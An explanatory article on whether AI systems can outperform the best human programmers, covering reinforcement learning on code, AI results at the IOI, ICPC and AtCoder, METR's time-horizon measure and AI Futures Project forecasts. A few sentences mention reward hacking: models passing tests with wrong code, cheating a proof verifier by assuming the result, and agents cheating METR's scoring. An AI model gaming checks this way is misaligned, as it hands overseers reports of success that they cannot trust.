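# Whether AI could outperform the best human programmers, and whether the singularity is a forecast or a science-fiction idea

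## What it would mean for a machine to outperform the best programmers

Automatic programming is the production of software by machines. Today those machines are language models, machine learning systems that are trained on text and code and produce both in reply to a prompt. People often pair the claim that these systems will program better than the best people with the claim that a machine with that skill would start a self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence. Many writers call this rise the singularity, though the word has several meanings. Programming gets this attention, rather than law or medicine, because AI systems are software, so a machine that writes better software could help build its successor.

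Whether AI has outperformed the best human programmers depends on how "outperform" and "best programmers" are defined. By one definition it did so in 2026, when an OpenAI system beat every human finalist at a leading programming contest, but by others this is still a forecast.

### How a language model gets better at code

A developer first trains the model on vast amounts of existing text and code, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well what comes next. The code it then writes looks right but is often wrong. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and the parameters are updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Code suits this method because scoring it doesn't require a human judge. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists compiling the program,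 running it and measuring test coverage among the outside checks that can supply the score.

In *CodeMidas*, for example, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI agents that went through 3,185 open-source codebases, removed working features, described what each missing feature should do, and built tests by running the original code. MiMo-V2.5, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, then had to rebuild the features. It had no access to the tests before grading, which recorded only a pass or fail.

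The model made 32 attempts at each task, and the update rule, GRPO, scored each attempt relative to the others. In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 8 of the 32 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and the update makes the model more likely to do what the successful attempts did. If all 32 fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. After the model trained on 5,545 such tasks, its pass rate on DeepSWE, a separate test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 10.0% to 21.7%.

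*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model trained to pass tests can pass them with code that is wrong on every input they leave out. The paper instead bases the reward on a verifier, a program that checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification, and gives partial credit for each part of the proof that holds. With this reward, the share of unseen software issues the agent resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. A model can cheat a verifier too, most simply by having it assume what the proof should establish.

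The method therefore improves performance on tasks whose results can be checked. All major general-purpose models now go through this sort of reinforcement learning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, and the advances have been greatest where answers are easy to verify. It is easy to verify that a function meets a stated specification, but not that a design will still be easy to change in five years, and there is no strong reason to expect skill at writing the function and skill at judging the design to improve together.

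An agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and continues over many steps without a person directing each one. It can try a fix and, if it fails, try another, whereas a language model by itself only replies.

Developers can also improve a model's performance by increasing test-time compute, the computation used to solve a problem rather than to train the model. This allows longer reasoning or more candidate solutions. If each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of success, twenty attempts will include at least one success about 88% of the time, but this helps only if a test or a judge can identify it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's entry, a model with a small controlling program for scaling up this computation, took about three hours to solve a problem on which its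 earlier attempts had failed. The research institute Epoch AI let an agent work on a single task for 19 days, at a cost of $2,600, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Any claim that a model can do something should therefore specify the computing budget.

### Four readings of the claim

People who say that machines will outperform top programmers may mean any of the following.

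| Reading | What counts as success | Who the machine is up against |
|---|---|---|
| Contest win | The highest score under the contest's rules and time limit | The human finalists |
| Professional task | The specified result, delivered better, faster or more cheaply | A skilled engineer given the same task |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | The company's whole coding staff, working without AI |
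| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers | A research staff as good as its top member throughout, working without AI |

Contests give the cleanest comparison because the opponents are among the best in the world and everyone faces the same problems, but they test a narrow range of skills. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the machine beat all 12 human finalists in both divisions, and adds that human programmers are not obsolete.

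MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and the evaluation organisation METR, tests agents on a professional task in which they must recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of roughly 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. The researchers estimate that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, the model would be about 6 to 49 times faster, and the engineer could charge at most about $3 an hour to match its price. The original code was public, and Epoch AI cannot rule out that the model had memorised some of it. No model in that round of testing recreated any of the largest programs.

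This comparison measures the machine against an estimate of what an engineer would need, which is quite different from competing directly with a top programmer. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* raises a similar objection to the tasks METR uses to track progress, because they compare machines with "competent" people, while the claim at issue concerns the best person at a leading AI company.

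The term Automated Coder comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes an AI so useful for coding that a company would rather lay off its engineers than give up the AI. *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact definition by comparing two versions of a present-day AI company. One has no human coders and may use 5% of its computing power to run the AI. The other has its human coders and no AI. The AI is an Automated Coder if the first company makes progress as fast as the second.

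*AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future that the same group published in April 2025, uses an older and much harder milestone, the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as a system that would let the company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 such engineers would have 6,000 agents, each doing in a day what its best engineer does in a month. Together, they would produce 900 times the output of 200 copies of that engineer. It is easy to get backwards which milestone is harder. When Eli Lifland explained the distinction on the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, the host at first took the superhuman coder for the easier target.

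A machine could do all of this without being able to judge what is worth coding. The AI Futures Project calls that ability "research taste", which means setting a direction, choosing which experiments to run and learning from their results. Using 1% of the company's computing power, a Superhuman AI Researcher must have as much research taste as a staff in which every researcher matched the project's best. It must also qualify as an Automated Coder. Such a system would make the company's human researchers unnecessary. The definition covers only AI research, so the system need not outperform anyone in law or medicine.

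### Hard cases

A compiler translates the source code that people write into the machine code that a processor executes. An expert can still beat a compiler on a short stretch of code, but nobody could write the machine code of a web browser by hand. If doing a specified task faster and more cheaply is enough, machines overtook the best programmers decades ago, but hardly anyone would accept that. This is presumably because the source code already fixes what the program must do, and working that out is most of what people now mean by programming. Companies still needed programmers once they had compilers. Language models could conceivably go the same way, with people writing ever more general descriptions and machines filling in the rest. The Automated Coder definition excludes that outcome, because under it the coding staff would be gone.

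A system that won every contest but could not maintain a fifteen-year-old payroll program would satisfy the contest reading, but its wins would be little evidence that it could replace a company's staff. Lifland and Jurkovic describe milestones between these two abilities. In the first, the agent changes up to 10,000 lines of code, with clear instructions and ready-made tests. It must then change more than 20,000 lines in a codebase of up to half a million. Next, it must work without the tests and with only a vague description of what the project should deliver. Later still, it must manage several codebases that depend on one another.

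In April 2025 Lifland guessed that AI would need about three months of progress at the 2024 pace to handle large codebases, and another six to work without tests and clear instructions. Two professional forecasters from FutureSearch guessed 11 and 18 months for the same two steps. All these guesses have very wide ranges, but it makes sense to expect the second step to take longer, since so much of the training depends on tests.

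A system that equalled the best engineer at a hundred times the cost would have the skill, and a company might gladly pay for it to find a fault that nobody else could, but it would not replace the staff. Lifland told AXRP that he counts a machine as succeeding at a task only if it is at least as efficient as a person, and the 5% cap on computing power in the definition of an Automated Coder serves a similar purpose. How long such a system would stay expensive is unclear. Lifland's median estimate in 2025 was that going from human cost and speed to 30 times cheaper and 30 times faster would take about seven months. In the MirrorCode results, costs did not fall consistently. On the same tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as its predecessor Opus 4.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5.

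The last case is a person who, working with an AI, beats the AI alone. That AI could still qualify as an Automated Coder, because the definition compares AI without people to people without AI. Lifland says outright that people would remain useful after the milestone, though the company could do without them. A stricter test would compare the machine with top programmers who may use any tool they like, including the machine itself. This test would get harder with every new model, and a machine would pass only when human involvement had stopped helping. The stricter test is probably the one that matters to someone wondering whether to train as a programmer.

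Programmers who work without AI are also becoming hard to find. In the same conversation, the host, Daniel Filan, who worked at METR at the time, said that METR could no longer properly measure how much AI speeds programmers up because nobody wants to give it up.

### Forecast, scenario and trope

A forecast is a dated or measurable claim with a probability. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each published a forecast for the arrival of the Automated Coder, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it arrives by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland's 50% date was January 2030 and his 90% date was October 2070. Such forecasts can be publicly checked against events. If development runs at full speed and there is still no Automated Coder in May 2030, that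 will be an outcome to which Kokotajlo gave at most a 10% chance.

A scenario is one detailed story about how things might go, and each of its details is unlikely. Lifland told AXRP that the goals *AI 2027* gives its machines had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. A writer also can't simply choose the most likely event at each step. If something drastic has a 3% chance of happening in any month, the most likely outcome each month is that nothing drastic happens, but the chance of at least one drastic event over two years is about 52%.

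A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* found the scenario's title odd because the forecasters' own median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028, 2030 and 2033. The reply was that 2027 was roughly each forecaster's single most likely year. The most likely year can be earlier than the median when the probability is concentrated in the early years and the rest is spread over decades.

A trope is a recurring device in fiction, such as the computer that redesigns itself and escapes its makers. It has no date or probability attached, so later events can't show it to be wrong. *AI 2027* reads as a story, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make it more engaging. But it was published with numerical forecasts, which readers can check against events.

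## Programming contests: AI systems against the best human contestants

AI systems have competed against leading human programmers in two kinds of contest. In an algorithm contest, the problems have exact answers, and hidden tests check each submitted program. A heuristic contest sets an optimisation problem whose best solution is impractical to find, such as planning a factory's production, and ranks programs by how good their solutions are.

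Most of the evidence comes from three competitions. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for school pupils, and the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) are for university teams. The AtCoder World Tour Finals bring around a dozen of the world's best competitive programmers to Japan each year, with separate divisions for algorithm and heuristic problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the IOI and the ICPC. AtCoder publishes the rules for its two divisions in *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) and *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026).

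| Contest | Who competes | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | School pupils, individually | Six problems in two five-hour sessions | Up to 100 points per problem, divided among subtasks; maximum 600 |
| ICPC World Finals (2025) | University teams of three, sharing one computer | 12 problems in five hours | A problem counts only if the program passes every hidden test |
| AtCoder algorithm final (2026) | Individual finalists | Five problems | 900 to 2,500 points per problem; maximum 8,300 |
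| AtCoder heuristic final (2026) | Individual finalists | One problem over two days | Quality of the solutions on hidden inputs |

An IOI subtask is the same problem under easier limits. A correct but slow program might earn the points for a list of a thousand numbers but miss those for a list of a million. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Roughly the top twelfth of contestants win gold.

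The ICPC gives no credit for a partly correct program. If two teams solve equally many problems, the one with less penalty time ranks higher. Each solved problem adds to a team's penalty time the minutes elapsed before the judge accepted it, plus 20 for every rejected attempt, so a problem solved after 100 minutes and two rejections adds 140. The top four teams win gold.

In AtCoder's heuristic division, contestants can resubmit every five minutes, but the ranking they see is provisional. AtCoder decides the final order by running only each contestant's last working submission on new inputs, so tuning a program to the inputs used for the live ranking doesn't help.

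The human competitors also differ. An IOI champion is the best school pupil of the year, while the AtCoder finals draw the strongest contest programmers of any age. An AtCoder result is therefore better evidence for a claim about the best human programmers.

### From AlphaCode to the 2025 finals

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) used a model trained on contest problems. According to Ficek and colleagues, it generated a very large set of programs, filtered out the bad ones and grouped the rest by how they behaved. Among the systems at the 2026 IOI with published methods, the strongest still works in a similar way.

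OpenAI entered a specialised system, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). It had extra reinforcement learning on code and a hand-built procedure for generating and choosing programs. It narrowly missed a bronze medal and placed in the 49th percentile, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, later passed the gold threshold within the official submission limit. At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system would have ranked sixth against 330 human contestants.

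OpenAI did better still at the 2025 ICPC World Finals, where its system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11 (The Decoder, *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, 2025). GPT-5, which was already publicly available, produced correct programs for 11 of the problems. An experimental model chose which programs to submit and solved the last problem on its ninth try. The eight rejections would have added 160 penalty minutes to a team's score, but penalties only break ties, and no human team solved all 12. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison (2025) that the models could run their code in a closed environment and had no internet access.

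Google's entry, a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved ten problems, eight of them within 45 minutes. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, calculate that this would have placed it second among the university teams. Gemini missed two problems that human teams solved, but within half an hour it solved problem C, which none of the 139 teams managed to solve.

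In Problem C, contestants must find the quickest way to fill a set of reservoirs through a network of ducts. Each duct can be open, closed or anywhere in between, so there are infinitely many possible settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a numerical priority. For any fixed priorities, dynamic programming, which builds an answer out of answers to smaller versions of the problem, finds the best setting of the ducts. The minimax theorem then reduces the task to finding the priorities that constrain the flow most. These lie at the bottom of a bowl-shaped surface, which a program can find by comparing two points, discarding the part of the range that can't contain the bottom, and repeating. These are all textbook techniques, and the hard part is seeing that they fit together here.

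A human still won AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final, where the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat an OpenAI model over ten hours. heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) gives the scores as about 1.81 trillion and 1.65 trillion, a margin of around 9.5%. The model, comparable to o3, finished ahead of every other human finalist. OpenAI didn't have a model good enough for the algorithm division that year, according to Understanding AI.

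That December, an AI agent entered by the Japanese company Sakana AI won an ordinary four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people. The agent was built on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The problem involved machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on, and contestants had to decide which to upgrade and when. The agent first built plans greedily, taking whatever step looked best at each point, and then improved them by simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected it to be hard for language models. He was surprised that the agent found a form of annealing he hadn't foreseen, and credited an enormous number of trials combined with the models' reasoning. He still thought people had done the greedy part better.

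### The AtCoder finals of July 2026

Twelve people and an OpenAI system competed in each division in 2026. Understanding AI reports that the organisers chose a problem designed to favour people for the heuristic final, but OpenAI's system still won by a wide margin. Heuristic scores don't convert directly into skill or time. Dębiak, who had beaten OpenAI's model a year earlier, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days of work to match the system's score, but he stressed how hard that is to estimate.

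The algorithm final followed the next day and lasted seven hours. OpenAI's system solved all five problems, for the full 8,300 points. The best human finalist, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300, according to The Decoder. No person solved problem C or E, so tour1st's points must have come from A (900), B (900) and D (2,500).

The contest was closer than the final score suggests. The system quickly solved A, B and C, which gave it 3,300 points, but after two hours and several attempts it had solved neither D nor E. It solved D after about three hours and E later. If it had solved neither, tour1st would have won by 1,000 points. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had usually solved everything within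 an hour. He also said that OpenAI couldn't have solved most of these problems six months before.

None of the 12 finalists solved problem C, but the AI system had little trouble with it. The system spent hours on problem D, which at least one person solved. How hard a problem is for people is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is for these systems, so the contest might have been closer or more one-sided with five different problems.

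### NVIDIA's run at the 2026 Olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) took place in Tashkent in August. Xu Qiwen, a student at Nanjing Foreign Language School, came first among nearly 400 contestants with 498.27 points, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics with 3 golds* (2026). NVIDIA ran an AI system on the same problems during the contest, and it scored 535.4. The threshold for a gold medal was 361.12. As far as Ficek and colleagues know, no AI system had outscored the top contestant on an IOI problem set before.

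NVIDIA has described how the system works in some detail. The team gathered 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from online programming platforms, and packaged each with automated tests. It then trained Nemotron-3-Ultra, NVIDIA's own 550-billion-parameter model, to imitate worked solutions by another language model, a method called supervised fine-tuning. For the live run, those solutions came from GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Fine-tuning on GLM-5.2's solutions raised Ultra's single-attempt score on the 2025 IOI problems from 45.5% to 59.4% of the available points.

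The team skipped code-specific reinforcement learning for Ultra because it cost too much. They did try it on a much smaller model, where it added less than two percentage points on the 2025 IOI problems after fine-tuning had added 25. Ficek and colleagues suspect this is partly because the update rule, GRPO, provides no training signal when every attempt at a problem earns the same score.

A score of 59.4% is about 356 points out of 600, well short of the 2025 gold threshold of 438.3. The rest of the gain came from test-time compute, through a procedure called GenCorrect. It has up to five rounds, and each round goes through the same steps for a problem:

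1. The model writes up to 200 candidate programs. The system compiles them and throws out the invalid ones.
2. The system chooses ten that differ from one another. It starts from a candidate that looks good on a rough local estimate, then keeps adding whichever remaining candidate is least similar to anything already chosen. Every other candidate joins the group of the chosen one it most resembles, and the best-looking program in each group goes forward.
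3. The system submits those ten programs and receives a score for each subtask.
4. It records the best score so far on every subtask. The next round's prompt contains this record and three earlier programs, selected to keep what already works, to attack the subtasks still missing and to preserve variety.

Step 2 compares each candidate *c* with every program *z* already chosen and adds the candidate whose smallest value of 1 − sim(*c*, *z*) is largest, where sim measures similarity. Suppose the system has chosen two programs. A candidate with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2 to them gets a value of 0.1, because it nearly duplicates one of them. A candidate with a similarity of 0.5 to both gets 0.5, so the system adds that one. Ten near-copies would probably fail on the same subtask, in which case submitting all ten would yield about as much information as submitting one.

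The record in step 4 lets the model combine partial successes. If one program earns 30 points on the first subtask and none on the second, and another earns none on the first and 40 on the second, the record shows 30 and 40, and the model can try to write a program that earns both scores. On the 2025 problems, a version of Ultra that learned from a different model averaged 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five.

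The IOI allows 50 submissions, enough for five rounds of ten. For the live run, NVIDIA left the first four rounds at 200 candidates each and increased the fifth to 1,000. To choose among them, the model wrote programs that generate test inputs, and the system ran every candidate on 100 of those inputs. The model also wrote a script to score the results against the subtask criteria, and the ten highest-ranked programs went to the judge.

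The system was set to write 1,800 candidate programs per problem, or 10,800 over the six problems, and submitted at most 300 of them, or one in 36. In tests on the 2025 problems, the fine-tuned model produced about 84,000 tokens, or fragments of words, per attempt. At that length, the live run would have produced about 900 million tokens.

NVIDIA used up to 760 of its GB300 processors to finish this work in ten hours of contest time. To generate many more answers in that time, the team also stored the model's numbers at lower precision. This made the model 3.7 times as fast but cut its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%.

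The system's score makes another win look more certain than it is. After the contest, the team ran the standard version of GenCorrect on the 2026 problems five times. The scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The lowest was just below the 498.27 scored by Xu, the best pupil, so this version usually wins but not always.

### How fair the comparisons are

Xu did not have 760 processors, and Ficek and colleagues concede that the contest equalised time and submissions but not resources. The 2025 AtCoder final had the same imbalance. According to heise, everyone there worked on identical hardware from AtCoder, but this presumably refers to the machines that ran the submitted programs, since a model like o3 needs a data centre.

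The hardware bill is irrelevant if the claim is that a machine can produce better programs than the best people in the same number of hours, just as nobody discounts a chess engine's win because it examined more positions. The bill is decisive if the machine must also be as cheap as a person, as Lifland requires for his milestones. The evidence on cheap systems is mixed. Sakana AI spent about $1,300 on its four-hour win, including some 4,800 calls to commercial models. But that was the agent's first win after many entries, and its rating across contests put it only 66th among active users. NVIDIA's smaller model, which uses 3 billion parameters at a time against Ultra's 55 billion, averaged 468 points on the 2025 IOI problems, a gold-medal score but well below what it would take to lead the field in most years. So far, the systems that beat the very best people have used a great deal of computing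 power, though The Decoder doesn't report how much OpenAI's AtCoder entry used.

NVIDIA's run was less well supervised than OpenAI's. The IOI did not oversee it or include it in the official ranking. A person could in principle have intervened, for instance by choosing which programs to submit, and no outsider was in a position to notice. There is no sign that this happened. The system used the IOI's own submission platform before the problems were public, and later runs gave similar scores, although NVIDIA carried those out as well. The team says it will release the model and the code for running it, which would let others repeat the test. If their scores matched, it would be hard to argue that the live score depended on human help.

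Outsiders could observe more of the other contests. At the 2025 ICPC finals, OpenAI's programs went directly to an official judge, and Google's system competed remotely under the organisers' guidance. But the ICPC confirmed only that Google's solutions were correct, and Lin and Cheng note that it did not validate the system that produced them. AtCoder's results are the most reliable of all these, because OpenAI's system competed in the contest itself and Dębiak reported its failed attempts as they happened.

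OpenAI also sponsored the 2026 AtCoder finals, and Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* lists both OpenAI and Google among the ICPC's long-term sponsors. A sponsor might influence the problems or see them early. There is no evidence that either happened at AtCoder, where the organisers reportedly favoured the humans when choosing the heuristic problem. They also offered 600,000 yen on top of the first prize to any human finalist who won the algorithm contest and beat the AI. Dębiak's verdict that OpenAI's system had "completely demolished" its human competitors carries some weight because he was the reigning champion, although he is also a former OpenAI employee.

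Selective reporting seems a more realistic worry than rigged problems. A company that runs its system privately alongside a contest can choose not to publish a poor score, whereas the result of an exhibition match is public, as OpenAI's loss in 2025 was. The public record of unofficial runs therefore probably makes AI systems look better than they are. Selective reporting can't explain the AtCoder wins, because those matches were announced in advance. The next ICPC World Finals open in Dubai on 15 November 2026, according to the ICPC (2026) schedule, and an AI entry there would be more convincing if its developer declared it beforehand.

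### Past problems and new ones

NVIDIA trained its system on 22,000 problems, so the system may be recalling answers instead of working them out. Practising on past problems isn't unfair in itself, since human contestants do it too, but memorising the answers to the test would be. The 2026 IOI results largely rule out memorisation because nobody had published the problems when the system ran. The 2025 results are weaker evidence. The team removed the 2025 problems from the training data but used them to decide how to set up the live system, so that system's scores on them may be too high. OpenAI says it did not train its systems specifically for each contest.

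The same difficulty affects benchmarks, the fixed sets of contest problems that researchers use to compare models between contests. Once a problem and its solutions are online, they can end up in the next model's training data. LiveCodeBench sorts its problems by date so that researchers can test a model on ones that appeared after its training. LiveCodeBench Pro uses olympiad-level problems, but top models now have little room to improve on it. In a comparison by Ficek and colleagues, GLM-5.2 solved 83.8% of its problems with one attempt each. The same model earned 66.0% of the points on the 2025 IOI, also with one attempt.

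A set of problems can also leave out something the models are bad at. In an interactive problem, the program must get some of its input by asking a judge program a limited number of questions. Suppose eight hidden cells each contain 0 or 1, and the program must find the third 0. It may ask for the sum of any stretch of cells. If the first four sum to 1, they contain three zeros, so the third 0 is among them. By halving the range each time, the program needs three questions instead of up to eight.

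*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 322 interactive problems from AtCoder, the IOI, the ICPC and Codeforces. Only 61 of the 1,395 problems in three earlier benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench Pro, were interactive. Even the best reasoning models tested had limited success. Most failures came from a wrong algorithm, but the programs also often broke the rules for communicating with the judge or sent it too many queries.

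These models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Sakana's winning agent also used, so the same models can do well in a contest and still show a clear gap on this benchmark. The gap may have narrowed since, because newer models have replaced the ones tested. The benchmark also has a model write a complete program without the rounds of feedback that contest systems rely on. Its results are a reason to distrust averages over contest problems, but not wins on problems that nobody had seen before.

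Another objection is that a contest statement specifies exactly what the program must do, and a judge checks the result automatically. Dębiak says AtCoder's algorithm problems require a lot of thought and relatively little code. The heuristic division partly answers this objection, because contestants must decide what a good solution looks like and when to stop improving it. But a computer still scores every submission, using a measure everyone knows in advance.

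NVIDIA's results suggest how much the checking matters. On the IOI, where the judge returns a score for each subtask, four further rounds of GenCorrect raised Ultra's average by 158 points, or 46%. On the ICPC, where the judge only accepts or rejects a program, further rounds raised its average from 9.0 solved problems to 9.6, with no improvement after the second round. There was less room to improve on the ICPC, but Ficek and colleagues also suspect that a rejection alone gives the model too little information. Much professional programming provides even less feedback.

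## Professional software engineering: what AI systems do and where they fall short

A contest program is finished once the judge accepts it, while a professional program may stay in use for decades. Other engineers review each change before it is added, someone has to update the program when tax rules or suppliers change, and someone has to take responsibility when it charges a customer twice.

The requirements are also less clear. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks connect to other tasks, goals shift during the work, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Suppose the staff of an online shop complain that refunds are slow. The cause could be the database, the bank or a manager who approves refunds only on Fridays, and an engineer has to find out which before writing any code. If the code is at fault, the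 people who wrote it may have left, and a fix could break an accounts report that nobody mentioned.

No single measurement covers all of professional software engineering. On the evidence so far, AI systems are strongest on self-contained tasks with results that a test can check, and much less dependable on other tasks.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI systems' ability at software work. It is the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The AI usually needs much less time.

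METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person finishes a task in two hours and another in eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring.

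METR next fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The curve relates success to the logarithm of task length, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

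Claude Opus 4.5, released by Anthropic in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) on METR's older set of tasks. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so (27/289)^k must equal 1/4, which makes k about 0.585. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third. A 40-hour task is 8.3 times as long as the 50% horizon, and 8.3^0.585 is about 3.45, so the curve gives odds of 1 to 3.45, or a success rate of 1/4.45 (22%).

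That last figure holds only if the curve keeps its shape far beyond most of the tasks that METR used to fit it. Even the 50% figure is uncertain. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The researcher who wrote the note, one of the method's main developers, says he doesn't know whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5.

A model's success rate also varies widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of 90-minute to 3-hour tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only with the mixed group.

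### Readings up to November 2026

Most of these readings come from Lee's summary of METR's chart. The last one comes from a newer set of tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
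| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set it used for Mythos Preview. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires both successes and failures, and a model that solves most of the hardest tasks fails too rarely. Only 31 of the set's 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just five of those (METR, 2026). For Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

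Errors in the human times also distort the result. They flatten the fitted curve, and for a model that succeeds on most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this could cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out any cut from zero to 60%. A 30% cut would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to a little over 8.

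The trend is more reliable than the estimate of any single model's horizon. If METR overestimated every task's length by 50%, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time was 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and more recent estimates are around four months. The recent acceleration is less certain than the long trend because it depends on the longest tasks, and nobody has been timed on most of those.

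*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with longer, more open-ended tasks. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from this update, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR only estimated how long people would need for the added tasks, so the week-long figure probably has the same weakness as the earlier long ones.

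In the update, METR also tested models' judgement by asking them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful. Designing evaluations isn't ordinary programming, but it resembles deciding what is worth building, which is part of an engineer's job.

### What the horizon leaves out

The people METR timed have about five years of relevant experience on average and start each task without prior context. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Somebody who already knows the codebase would be faster, and so would a top engineer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. At ten times the speed, the expert would finish a task that METR counts as 40 hours in four. A 40-hour time horizon is therefore not evidence that a model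 can do what a top engineer does in a week.

METR gave successive models largely the same kind of task, and the length of task they could handle rose from seconds to hours, which is real progress at well-specified programming. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that this measure shows almost nothing of substance, because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. That conclusion goes too far, but his objections about realism are sound, and METR makes most of them itself. A computer scores every task, no task involves working with others, and few penalize a single mistake. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

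The tasks probably also make AI look more capable than it is, because they are scored automatically, like those developers use for reinforcement learning. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects to the 50% standard itself. He considers unreliability the main problem with generative AI, and a graph based on 50% success doesn't address it. How much this matters depends on how quickly failures are caught. A company can try again if a test rejects bad attempts in seconds, but even 80% is poor if customers are the first to notice a failure. A project with five steps that each succeed independently 80% of the time succeeds as a whole only 33% of the time. METR says that some work needs a success rate above 98% to be worth automating, but it can't measure horizons at 99%,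 which would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty.

### SWE-bench and the limits of automatic tests

SWE-bench instead uses problems that programmers have already solved. In each task, the agent receives an open-source codebase and a report of a bug or missing feature. The agent changes the code, and the benchmark runs tests that the project's own programmers wrote for their solution. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that human reviewers checked, and for some time scores on it were standard in announcements of new models.

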